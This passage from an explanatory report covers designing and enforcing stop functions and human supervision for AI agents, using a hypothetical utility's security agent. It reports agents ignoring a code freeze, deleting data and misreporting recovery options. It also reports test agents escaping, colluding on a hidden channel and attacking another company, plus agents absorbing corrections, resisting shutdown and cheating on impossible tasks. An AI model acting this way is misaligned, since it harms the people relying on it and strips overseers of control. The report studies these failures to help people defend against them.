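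Revoking every credential would also prevent the agent from observing, which the utility's table of modes allows it to do while stopped. The utility can avoid this by issuing separate credentials for reading and for making changes.

### What a stop function must satisfy

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation for assessing AI systems, adapt the requirements for a stop function from the robot safety standard ISO 10218-1. They apply them to systems whose malfunction could injure people or cause very high financial losses. The stop function must:

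- have priority over all the system's other functions;
- shut down every threat that comes from the parts under the system's control;
- give people a way to control threats that come from the system itself;
- remain active until somebody resets it;
- allow a reset only by explicit confirmation.

A stop order's priority matters most when the system is busy. Suppose the agent had submitted all forty revocations at once during the storm, and the supervisor's stop order had queued behind them. At 20 actions a minute, the order would have waited two minutes, and every engineer would have lost access before the controller read it. Stop orders therefore need a path separate from the action queue. They also need to persist through a restart, because if the controller stores the stop only in working memory, restarting it will release the agent.

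The stop path also has to work when something else has failed. For robots, DGUV describes a control system with two processors that compare their data and can each shut the machine down, so a single fault does not disable the stop. Kang and colleagues' SecODD framework also provides two channels for its halt. The utility could have the controller reject the agent's commands and the identity system separately revoke the agent's credentials. If each channel fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000. But if both depend on a login server that is down once in 200 attempts, the stop will fail about once in 200. An intruder may well be attacking that server, so at least one channel should work without it.

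A disconnected stop button is also dangerous. Some robots have a plug-in control handset with an emergency button that does nothing when the handset is unplugged. DGUV requires staff to store such handsets where nobody can press the inactive button by mistake. The utility should likewise remove the stop button for an old version of the agent from its dashboards, and test the current version's button in drills.

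### How many actions get through

If a stop takes five minutes to work, the agent can complete 100 actions first. Those five minutes include the time to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent, send the order and carry it out. A faster button shortens only the time to send the order and carry it out.

The agent's own actions may be a small part of the total. Let *r* be the number of actions a minute, *d* the delay in minutes before the agent stops, *h* the number of helper agents to which it has delegated work at the same speed, and *e* the extra time before the stop reaches them. Let *q* be the number of commands still waiting in a queue when the agent stops, and *s* the number of actions scheduled for later. If nobody cancels the queue or the schedule, the number that take effect is

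*N* = *rd* + *hr*(*d* + *e*) + *q* + *s*

If two helpers stop a minute after the agent, 12 commands are queued and five jobs are scheduled for the night, then *N* = 100 + 240 + 12 + 5 = 357. An analyst who watched only the agent's own activity would see 100.

A stop order must therefore apply to the task as well as the agent. The controller could attach the same task number to everything the agent queues, delegates or schedules, and check before each action whether anyone has stopped that task. DGUV describes a comparable rule for factories, where an emergency stop must normally halt dangerous movement throughout an installation. Engineers may divide a very large installation into sections, but only if the sections are recognisable from the layout and marked by signs, and staff know what each button stops.

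Cancelling every scheduled job can also be a mistake. One of the five might reconnect a healthy computer that the agent isolated as a precaution, and another might end high-impact mode after its two-hour limit. The controller should suspend jobs like the reconnection and show them to staff, but let any timer that reduces the agent's authority keep running.

Robot makers must publish how far and for how long each robot keeps moving after a stop, including at maximum speed and load, and the installer must confirm the figures on site. The utility could measure a similar stopping distance for its agent by running it at full speed on a copy of the network, ordering a stop without warning, and counting the changes that still reach a device.

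### Stopping at checkpoints

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a hardened version of the OpenClaw agent software for regulated industries. An operator can pause and resume a session, but a stopped session can never run again. A separate command stops every agent at once. If an agent is waiting for a person's approval when the stop arrives, the software abandons the request, so a late approval cannot trigger the action.

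An agent's code has to call a *checkpoint* between actions, where it waits if an operator has ordered a pause and exits if an operator has ordered a stop. Metere chose not to have the software cut an agent off in the middle of an action because forced termination can leave shared data half changed. At the utility, it could leave the control room with its old computer already isolated and its spare still off.

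However, the stop works only when the code reaches a checkpoint, and an agent caught in a loop or waiting for a tool that never replies will not reach one. Even when the code works properly, wider spacing between checkpoints can delay the stop. At 20 actions a minute, a checkpoint after every action delays the stop by at most three seconds, while a checkpoint after every ten actions can delay it by up to 30 seconds. If the supervisor's order had arrived at the start of a ten-action batch during the storm, the agent would have revoked the last ten engineers' credentials before stopping. Metere aims for the controller to respond in under a second, but that does not limit how long the agent takes to reach its next checkpoint.

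Agents have also carried on after being told to stop, so a stop cannot rely only on the agent's cooperation. Adding a deadline would keep most of the benefit of checkpoints. The agent halts at its next checkpoint, and if it has not halted within 15 seconds, the controller revokes its credentials. Staff may then have to repair a half-finished operation, but only when the orderly stop has failed.

### Undoing actions and keeping the records

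For each reversible action, enclawed also stores an inverse that undoes it, such as restoring an account that the agent blocked. A rollback runs the inverses for a chosen number of the latest actions, starting with the most recent. If one inverse fails, the software records the failure and continues with the others. By default, the store can use up to half of the computer's memory. When it is full, the software removes the oldest entries and treats those actions as final.

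The time available for a rollback therefore depends on how busy the agent has been. A store with room for 1,000 entries would cover 50 minutes at 20 actions a minute. An intruder who could make the agent perform hundreds of trivial reversible actions could push out the entry staff needed. The store is in working memory, so switching off the machine in a category 0 stop could destroy the quickest means of repairing what the agent had done, and the utility should keep a copy elsewhere.

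A stop should not automatically trigger a rollback. Of the 30 accounts the agent blocked in the storm, perhaps 29 belonged to genuine engineers and the intruder had stolen the other. Unblocking all 30 accounts would let the intruder back in. Someone should check the list first, which takes time, but the list won't grow while the agent is stopped.

Staff need reliable records to do this. In enclawed's log, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. But deleting entries from the end leaves the chain intact, as Metere acknowledges, and those entries cover the actions just before a stop. He recommends sending the log to a separate system or to storage that nobody can overwrite. The utility should also record the stop order, including who gave it, when each channel carried it out and which actions took effect afterwards.

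### When standing still is unsafe

Switching off a robot vacuum cleaner makes it safe, but Poretschkin and colleagues observe that a moving driverless car might have to slow down gradually and warn others. They require organisations to tell users that stopping a system can create risks of its own, because a threat may continue while the system does nothing. If malicious software infects another of the utility's computers every two minutes and an analyst needs 20 minutes to take over from the agent, ten more computers could be infected in the meantime.

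The planned alternative to standing still can also cause harm, as an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from the investigators' reports:

| Seconds after the taxi hit her | Event |
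|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi strikes the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find it already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to end the manoeuvre |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

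The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for as much as 100 feet if her body had not made the wheel slip.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose its response to a collision based on details such as the point of impact and apparent severity. In many cases it pulled out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. This time it mistook a frontal collision for a side impact and chose to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering firm Exponent also found that the taxi had failed to recognise it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Pulling over therefore had little benefit.

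Pulling over was the taxi's way of reaching its minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that SAE International's definition of the term does not guarantee the least possible risk, despite the name. The taxi had recently tracked a pedestrian, struck something and then lost sight of her. He argues that the taxi should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. It waited only a twentieth of a second, although the staff connected within five seconds.

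Staying still is also dangerous, because another driver may hit a car stopped in a traffic lane. But waiting a few seconds would have added little to that risk, and the information available to the software gave strong reasons to doubt its assessment of the collision. A fallback that involves further action should have its own guard condition, based on evidence from a source other than the component that may have failed. For instance, before the utility's controller switches a control room to its spare computer, it should check that the spare is running and that the intruder has not already reached it. If the check fails or returns no result, an operator should decide.

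Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 million miles without such a collision to show that the rate was below even one in 10 million miles. Ordinary driving was therefore unlikely to expose the flaw in time. Poretschkin and colleagues call for tests in which engineers deliberately trigger each relevant fault and check that the system reaches its safe state. They also ask the organisation to specify in advance how much damage it would accept before the system reaches that state. Cruise recalled 950 driverless systems and wrote a software update that, it said, would have kept the taxi still. When it filed the recall, it had installed the update only on its supervised test fleet, and it promised to update the driverless fleet before resuming driverless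 operations.

### The stop as a target

Anyone who can stop the agent can deprive the utility of the agent's services. Suppose staff need 45 minutes to investigate a stop and restart the agent, and an intruder can trigger a stop by forging an alarm. Eight forged alarms would keep the agent out of action for six hours. The intruder could do more damage by stopping the agent at a critical moment, such as halfway through a switch to a spare computer.

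Requiring two people to approve every stop would make this harder, but it would also delay genuine stops. If finding the second person takes three minutes, an agent at full speed can take another 60 actions. Poretschkin and colleagues expect an organisation that restricts who may use the stop to give detailed reasons based on the risks. Letting everyone on the network use the stop is no better. Metere notes that enclawed has no system for identifying users, so each organisation must add its own before it can say who may stop an agent.

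The utility can set different conditions for each way of triggering a stop. A physical button in the control room could work without a login, because an intruder on the network cannot press it. A remote order should come from an identified member of staff. Automatic alarms can follow the two-step rule, under which a full stop requires a second, independent alarm or a person's confirmation. However the agent is stopped, the scripted isolations that analysts can start themselves must keep working.

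Frequent false stops are also dangerous because staff may disable the stop to get on with their work. Factories sometimes need to bypass an emergency-stop circuit briefly, for example while moving a handset from one robot to another. DGUV recommends a timer on the bypass, since a button can stick and people may lock it down for convenience. The utility could apply the same rule to maintenance that takes the stop out of service. The agent should be in advisory mode throughout, and stay there if the timer expires before the stop is working again.

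### Who may stop and who may restart

A needless stop usually does less harm than a needless restart during an attack, and there is less time to decide on a stop. One analyst on duty should therefore be able to stop the agent without asking anyone, and explain afterwards. Restarting should require a supervisor who knows why the agent stopped. If the agent can isolate control-room computers, a second person should also approve the restart, in case an intruder has stolen the supervisor's account. The agent should have no part in the decision to restart it. Governments may also claim the power to order a stop, which is a legal question.

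Releasing the stop and starting the agent should be separate acts. DGUV explains that unlocking the emergency button on an industrial robot must not set the machine moving, and somebody has to operate another control to start it. For the utility, releasing the stop could mean only that the supervisor has accepted the explanation. Before starting the agent, staff would still need to empty its queue, confirm that its helpers have stopped, finish or reverse any unfinished operation, and cancel unused approvals. They would then issue new credentials and start it in advisory mode, where it would have to earn its other permissions again.

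These steps could easily take an hour, and an analyst who knows that may hesitate to press the button when the evidence is unclear. A category 2 pause is less disruptive. Any analyst could order one, and a supervisor could end it within minutes if no one had found a fault and the monitor showed that the agent had changed nothing during the pause. If neither point was clear after, say, ten minutes, the controller would revoke the agent's credentials and turn the pause into a full stop.

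## Why do stops fail when an AI agent is running?

A well-designed stop can still fail if it is only an instruction that nothing enforces, if nobody orders it in time, or if the agent acknowledges the order but continues with its plan. An agent's objective may also reward it for avoiding a stop. Unenforced instructions and late orders have already caused damage in practice. The evidence for the other failures comes mainly from theory, invented scenarios and laboratory tests.

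### The stop was only an instruction

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should make no more changes. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

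The freeze failed because nothing enforced it. It forbade every change, but the agent kept all its permissions, including access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. Both changes limit the agent from outside the model, as the utility's controller does. The agent's wrong advice about the rollback also shows that its own account may be false, so after a stop, staff should use logs and backups to establish what it did and whether they can undo it.

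An instruction can also be lost during a long task. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that the AI agent OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox. She had asked it to suggest emails to delete or archive and to wait for her approval, and this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's working history to fit the model's limited memory, and she concluded that her instruction had been lost as a result. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

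Suppose the software condenses the agent's history 20 times during a task, and each summary has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the instruction. The chance that the instruction is still in the history at the end is then only 36 per cent. A controller that stores the mode separately avoids this problem, because condensing the history does not change the controller's record.

Many users depend on whatever stop the developer has built. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that could act autonomously had none: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users little opportunity to intervene once a task had begun.

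The researchers based these figures on public documentation and did not test the agents' behaviour. A product may have a stop that its documentation omits, and a documented stop button may do no more than send the agent a message.

Staufer and colleagues also found that on some business platforms, a customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. This makes a stop harder to justify. In the earlier cost example, a full stop was worthwhile if the chance that the danger was real exceeded 16.7 per cent. If the only button stops ten such agents, a needless stop costs ten times as much and the threshold rises to 66.7 per cent. Staff would then have a financial reason to leave an agent running even when it was probably malfunctioning.

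### Nobody with the authority to stop it understood the danger

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how the test was scored. The dates below come from METR, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a technical report by OpenAI.

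| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message channel, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
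| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which AI model was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model's family in stages |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. One team had seen the message channel in May, and the staff who investigated the June alert had linked that alert to agents using such a channel. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents could have kept the tests stopped, but OpenAI says that in early July neither the channel's existence nor its significance was apparent to them.

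Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, which came from new runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July. The decision to restart probably mattered more. After the outage, OpenAI paused some tests, repaired the weakness it had found and resumed two days later. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message channel. The repair fixed one weakness, but those in charge did not yet understand how the agents were cooperating.

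It is unclear what ended most of the attack. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped at once, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. It thinks an unexpected outside process probably ended them, because they had not discussed running out of time, but it did not confirm this. The interruption was probably not a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not detect the activity that led to its investigation until a week later. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them attributed the resulting error to an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. Revoking access had protected Hugging Face, but it had not stopped the agent, which still had its task.

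After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. Meanwhile, agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. At 20 actions a minute, the utility's agent could complete 6,680 actions in that time. OpenAI then had to find every copy of the model. It reported that it had shut down the model family by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. A stop order can reach every copy only if the organisation knows where they are, so the utility should keep a current list of its agents and their helpers.

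Training pauses and proposals for new laws followed the incident, and OpenAI also changed how staff respond to alerts. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. In June, staff let an agent run despite incomplete information, which under the new rule would be a reason to pause it. This default suits tests because a needless pause mostly wastes time, while a missed attack can harm people outside the company.

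The rule can still be slow. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause may come an hour after detection. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that judgement in hindsight. After attackers moved through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

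A deadline for pausing also requires someone with the authority to order the pause. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses AI developers' safety frameworks and other public documents to model how a typical developer controls its internal AI agents. The documents named someone who could expand a deployment, but nobody who could reduce one, or who could pause, restrict or redirect an agent's work. Developers may have assigned these powers privately, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. But if the on-call engineer does not know who holds them, the agent keeps running while she finds out. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes clarifying who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration.

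### The agent accepts the correction but keeps its plan

Suppose an analyst tells the utility's agent to stop revoking field engineers' credentials. The agent confirms the instruction, then blocks the same engineers' connections at the firewall. It has obeyed the wording, but the engineers still cannot log in. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a governance framework for military AI agents, calls this *correction absorption*. An agent that revises its plan after each new instruction can fit a correction into the plan and change very little of what it does.

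Sahoo measures the problem with a ratio:

correction ratio = change in behaviour that occurred / change that the person intended

A ratio of 1 means the correction was fully effective, and a ratio near 0 means the agent offset almost all of it. Before deployment, an agent would need a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones.

In an invented scenario, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a target. The commander orders them to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target area. The framework then restricts the drones to reversible actions, and the commander resets the beliefs the drone formed from the false data.

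A measure other than the ratio triggered the restriction in this scenario. Sahoo divides the ratio by its required value of 0.6, which gives a correction score of 0.67. The framework takes the lowest of six such scores and restricts the drones if it falls below 0.6. Here the lowest was 0.58, the score for the gap between the drones' beliefs and the commander's. The correction score has its own alert level of 0.6, but the ratio would have had to fall below 0.36 to reach it, so a drone that disregarded more than half of an order would not have set off an alert for that reason alone.

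A stop order needs a stricter test, in which only a ratio of 1 is acceptable. If the utility's agent slows from 20 actions a minute to five after a stop order, its ratio is 0.75, but it could still revoke 40 engineers' credentials in eight minutes. Even at a ratio of 0.9, it would take two actions a minute.

Sahoo also suggests occasionally sending agents small corrections that they cannot distinguish from routine commands, to test whether their behaviour changes. The utility could tell its agent to drop a harmless proposal and then watch for another action with the same effect. It would need to check results, such as who can still log in, as well as the agent's commands. Sahoo reports no measurements from real drones, so it is unknown how often agents absorb corrections in the field.

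### The objective gives a reason to avoid the stop

If an agent's only objective is to finish a task, a plan that makes a stop less likely will score better than one that does not, because a stop would prevent the agent from finishing. This is true even if nobody gave the agent a goal of staying switched on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) examines when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, the agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan, abandon it, or propose it and let the person decide whether to stop it.

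Suppose the agent thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Its options have these expected values:

- Carry out the plan: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Abandon it: 0.
- Let a perfectly informed person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, because she allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

The agent does best by leaving the decision to her. The gain comes from her knowing something that the agent does not, and it shrinks as the agent becomes more certain or she becomes less reliable. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *ε*, whether the plan is good or bad, the third option is worth

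0.6 × 10 × (1 − *ε*) − 0.4 × 20 × *ε* = 6 − 14*ε*

and the gain disappears once she is wrong about 43 per cent of the time. A more confident agent tolerates far fewer mistakes:

| Agent's probability that the plan is good | Value of carrying it out | Value if a perfectly informed person decides | Gain over the agent's best other option | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
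| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

An agent that is 90 per cent sure of its plan would expect to do better by ignoring an analyst who is wrong one time in five. This is a serious weakness in security work, where an intruder can forge evidence that leads the agent to a harmful plan and, by making it confident, gives it less reason to accept a stop. In Sahoo's scenario, the drone that had gathered the most support for the false target was the one that resisted the order.

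The off-switch game also assumes that the agent's payoff is whatever benefits the person. An agent trained to earn a high test score has a different payoff, so uncertainty about the person's wishes gives it no reason to wait for her decision. The game therefore describes a property that designers might aim for, but existing agents may not have it.

An agent might also learn from previous stops to avoid the circumstances that usually lead people to stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which is more valuable. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is outside in the rain, a person switches it off and carries it in. Suppose sorting earns 1 point, fetching earns 1.5, and an interrupted trip earns nothing. Going outside then earns 0.75 on average, so the robot learns to stay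 indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. They show that Q-learning, a common method of learning from rewards, has this property. It estimates an action's value from the best step that could follow, even if a person forces a different one. A related method, Sarsa, uses the step that actually follows, so interruptions affect what it learns unless designers modify it. These results hold only if interruptions leave the agent enough chances to explore. They also cover only what an agent learns from being stopped. An agent that can plan ahead might predict a stop it has never experienced and act to prevent it.

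*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) describes the *shutdown problem* of finding an objective under which an agent does useful work, shuts down when a person presses a button, and tries neither to prevent the press nor to cause it. If finishing a task is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth nothing, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent has a reason to press the button itself or to alarm people into pressing it.

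One proposed solution is to give the agent 10 points when someone presses the button, so that both outcomes have the same value. The agent then has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If it lost even a tenth of a point by repairing a broken button, it would leave the button broken. It would also have no reason to make sure its helper agents obeyed the button. Soares and colleagues left the problem open because they found no solution that met all their requirements.

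*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports experiments in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. How often they did so depended on how the instructions were worded.

The Hugging Face incident points to a simpler way an objective can keep an agent going. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent, and some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message channel. Agents with more room to work on a problem were also more likely to join the channel. These are correlations, but they fit METR's finding from the agents' recorded reasoning that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR also found that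 some joined the attack even though they had recognised that it was outside their assignment.

An agent with an impossible task and a large budget may never stop on its own. A fixed limit on each task would stop it even if nobody had noticed anything wrong. The utility's controller could put the agent in the stop state after 200 actions on a task, which take ten minutes at full speed. The limit would sometimes interrupt useful work during a real intrusion, so a supervisor should be able to extend it. The controller must do the counting and include the actions of any helpers, or the agent could get around the limit by delegating the rest of the task.

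## Can people supervise a system that changes mode?

A supervisor has to know what an agent may currently do without her before she can approve, correct or stop it. Under the utility's table of modes, an agent that could only propose isolating a control-room computer at noon may be allowed to isolate one without asking at one o'clock. An analyst who missed the change will wait for a request that the agent won't send. She can just as easily forget that high-impact mode ends after two hours, and assume that the agent is still containing an intruder when it is waiting for her approval.

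### Mode error in the cockpit

A *mode error* is acting as if a system were in a different mode from the one it is in. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, examined such errors among airline pilots, whose flight computers offered at least five ways of changing altitude. One of their cases is the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of an altitude that the pilot had entered earlier, so the automation began to level off.
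2. The pilot selected a lower altitude. During levelling-off, that input also switches the aircraft into a mode called open descent.
3. In open descent, the engines go to idle, the automation controls speed by pitching the nose up or down, and it ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier.
4. To hold the selected speed without power, the aircraft descended much too fast.
5. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact. With the engines at idle, they could not recover, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

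Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know he was within 200 feet of the earlier target, so he had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one on the display. An AI agent's controls could have the same flaw. If typing "isolate computer 14" produced a proposal in advisory mode but isolated the computer in high-impact mode, an analyst who mistook the mode could cut off a control room when they wanted only a proposal.

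Older devices changed mode only when somebody operated them. A flight computer also changes mode when it reaches a target or to keep the aircraft within safe limits, and the utility's controller demotes the agent automatically. A supervisor can then make a mode error by doing nothing, because she is relying on a mode that has ended.

Sarter and Woods also put 20 airline pilots through rare, difficult events in a simulator. When they had to abandon a take-off, 65 per cent did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. Another 15 per cent could explain this afterwards but had not acted on it. Only four pilots responded entirely correctly, and one of those was just following the standard procedure. In another event, the aircraft lost the radio signal that guides its descent, and the display showed this by removing two symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice,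 although they were looking straight at the display.

The researchers chose events that would expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge, so these figures do not measure how often pilots make mistakes on ordinary flights. But ordinary flights had not revealed those gaps, even to the pilots themselves. Similarly, an analyst who has worked with the utility's agent for a year without problems may never have seen it lose a mode in the middle of an attack.

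### What more automation does to its supervisors

Researchers have tested more generally whether people become worse at taking over as a system does more of the work. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation (DOA) and by people's results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that results rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that they fell each time.

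| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and reduce workload, but it also left people less aware of the situation and less able to take over. The correlations use only rankings, so they show how consistent each effect was, not how large. Results also varied between experiments. Awareness fell in five, showed no effect in four and rose in two.

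Performance fell most after a failure when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing an action. Across the six experiments that compared systems on both sides of that boundary, the correlation was −0.90. However, the individual results suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a failure. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports a separate experiment that fits the same pattern. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but the pilot controlled the weapon's release than under full automation.

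The utility's agent already crosses this boundary in advisory mode, because it proposes a response. If the meta-analysis applies to security work, analysts may lose some skill even in the mode that looks safest. An agent that listed suspicious logins without recommending a response would leave more of the thinking to the analyst.

Researchers dispute whether the results apply to such work. Most of the participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed nuclear crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews' awareness increased with automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

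Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The automation, a computerised system that helped the crews follow procedures, never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and a working support system might well help a crew deal with that. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew what the readings were. Each condition had only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings of how far they felt "out of the loop" did follow the predicted pattern.

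The first of these objections matters most for the utility. A crew supported by sound automation may cope very well with a broken valve, and so may an analyst facing an intrusion while her agent is working properly. In the storm, however, the agent itself was wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment provides little evidence about that situation, and most of the relevant evidence comes from novices doing simpler tasks.

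### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot crew had to authorise the launch against the Tornado. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, their screen showed the returning aircraft as a radar-homing missile heading directly for them. The battery queried the aircraft's identification system and received no answer. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired.

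The inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It also found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats, rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. A 2005 Defense Science Board review described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and noted that operators learned to trust its software. The review recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training.

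A person approved the launch, but nearly everything they could see came from the system that had made the mistake. Requiring approval could have prevented the shooting only if the crew had other evidence or enough time to get it. The utility's analysts would be in much the same position if they had only the agent's own summary to read before approving its request.

### How people approve an agent's requests

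Programmers who use AI agents make far more approval decisions than missile crews did. The AI developer Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, but only 3 per cent of its individual requests for permission.

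Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger. For a more direct test, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

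| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Automatic check | 937 of 1,053 | 89.0% |
| Either of the two | 943 of 1,053 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that the testers blocked only six commands that the automatic check had allowed. Requiring a person's approval in addition to the automatic check would therefore have added about half a percentage point. The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

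The company was measuring its own product, and it published the results while announcing that the automatic check would become the default. The testers were not protecting anything of their own, so analysts guarding their employer's network might do much better. A second comparison looked at real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. But users choose the setting themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the utility's agent makes changes of this kind.

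Many users stop approving actions individually. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. In an earlier study by the same company, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, The Decoder reports. According to Blockchain News, the figure exceeded 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions, and interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 per cent of turns. The study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that part of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they dislike, since the product originally asked for approval of every action.

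Experienced users thus seem to check fewer actions in advance and step in more often while the agent works. That may be a sensible way to supervise coding, since an earlier version of the code is usually available. The figures do not show whether users interrupt at the right moments, and nine interruptions in a hundred turns would help little if the harmful action came in one of the other 91.

### When requests arrive faster than people can read them

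Suppose the utility's agents send 120 approval requests an hour, and an analyst needs two minutes to review each one properly. The work amounts to

120 requests × 2 minutes = 240 minutes of review an hour

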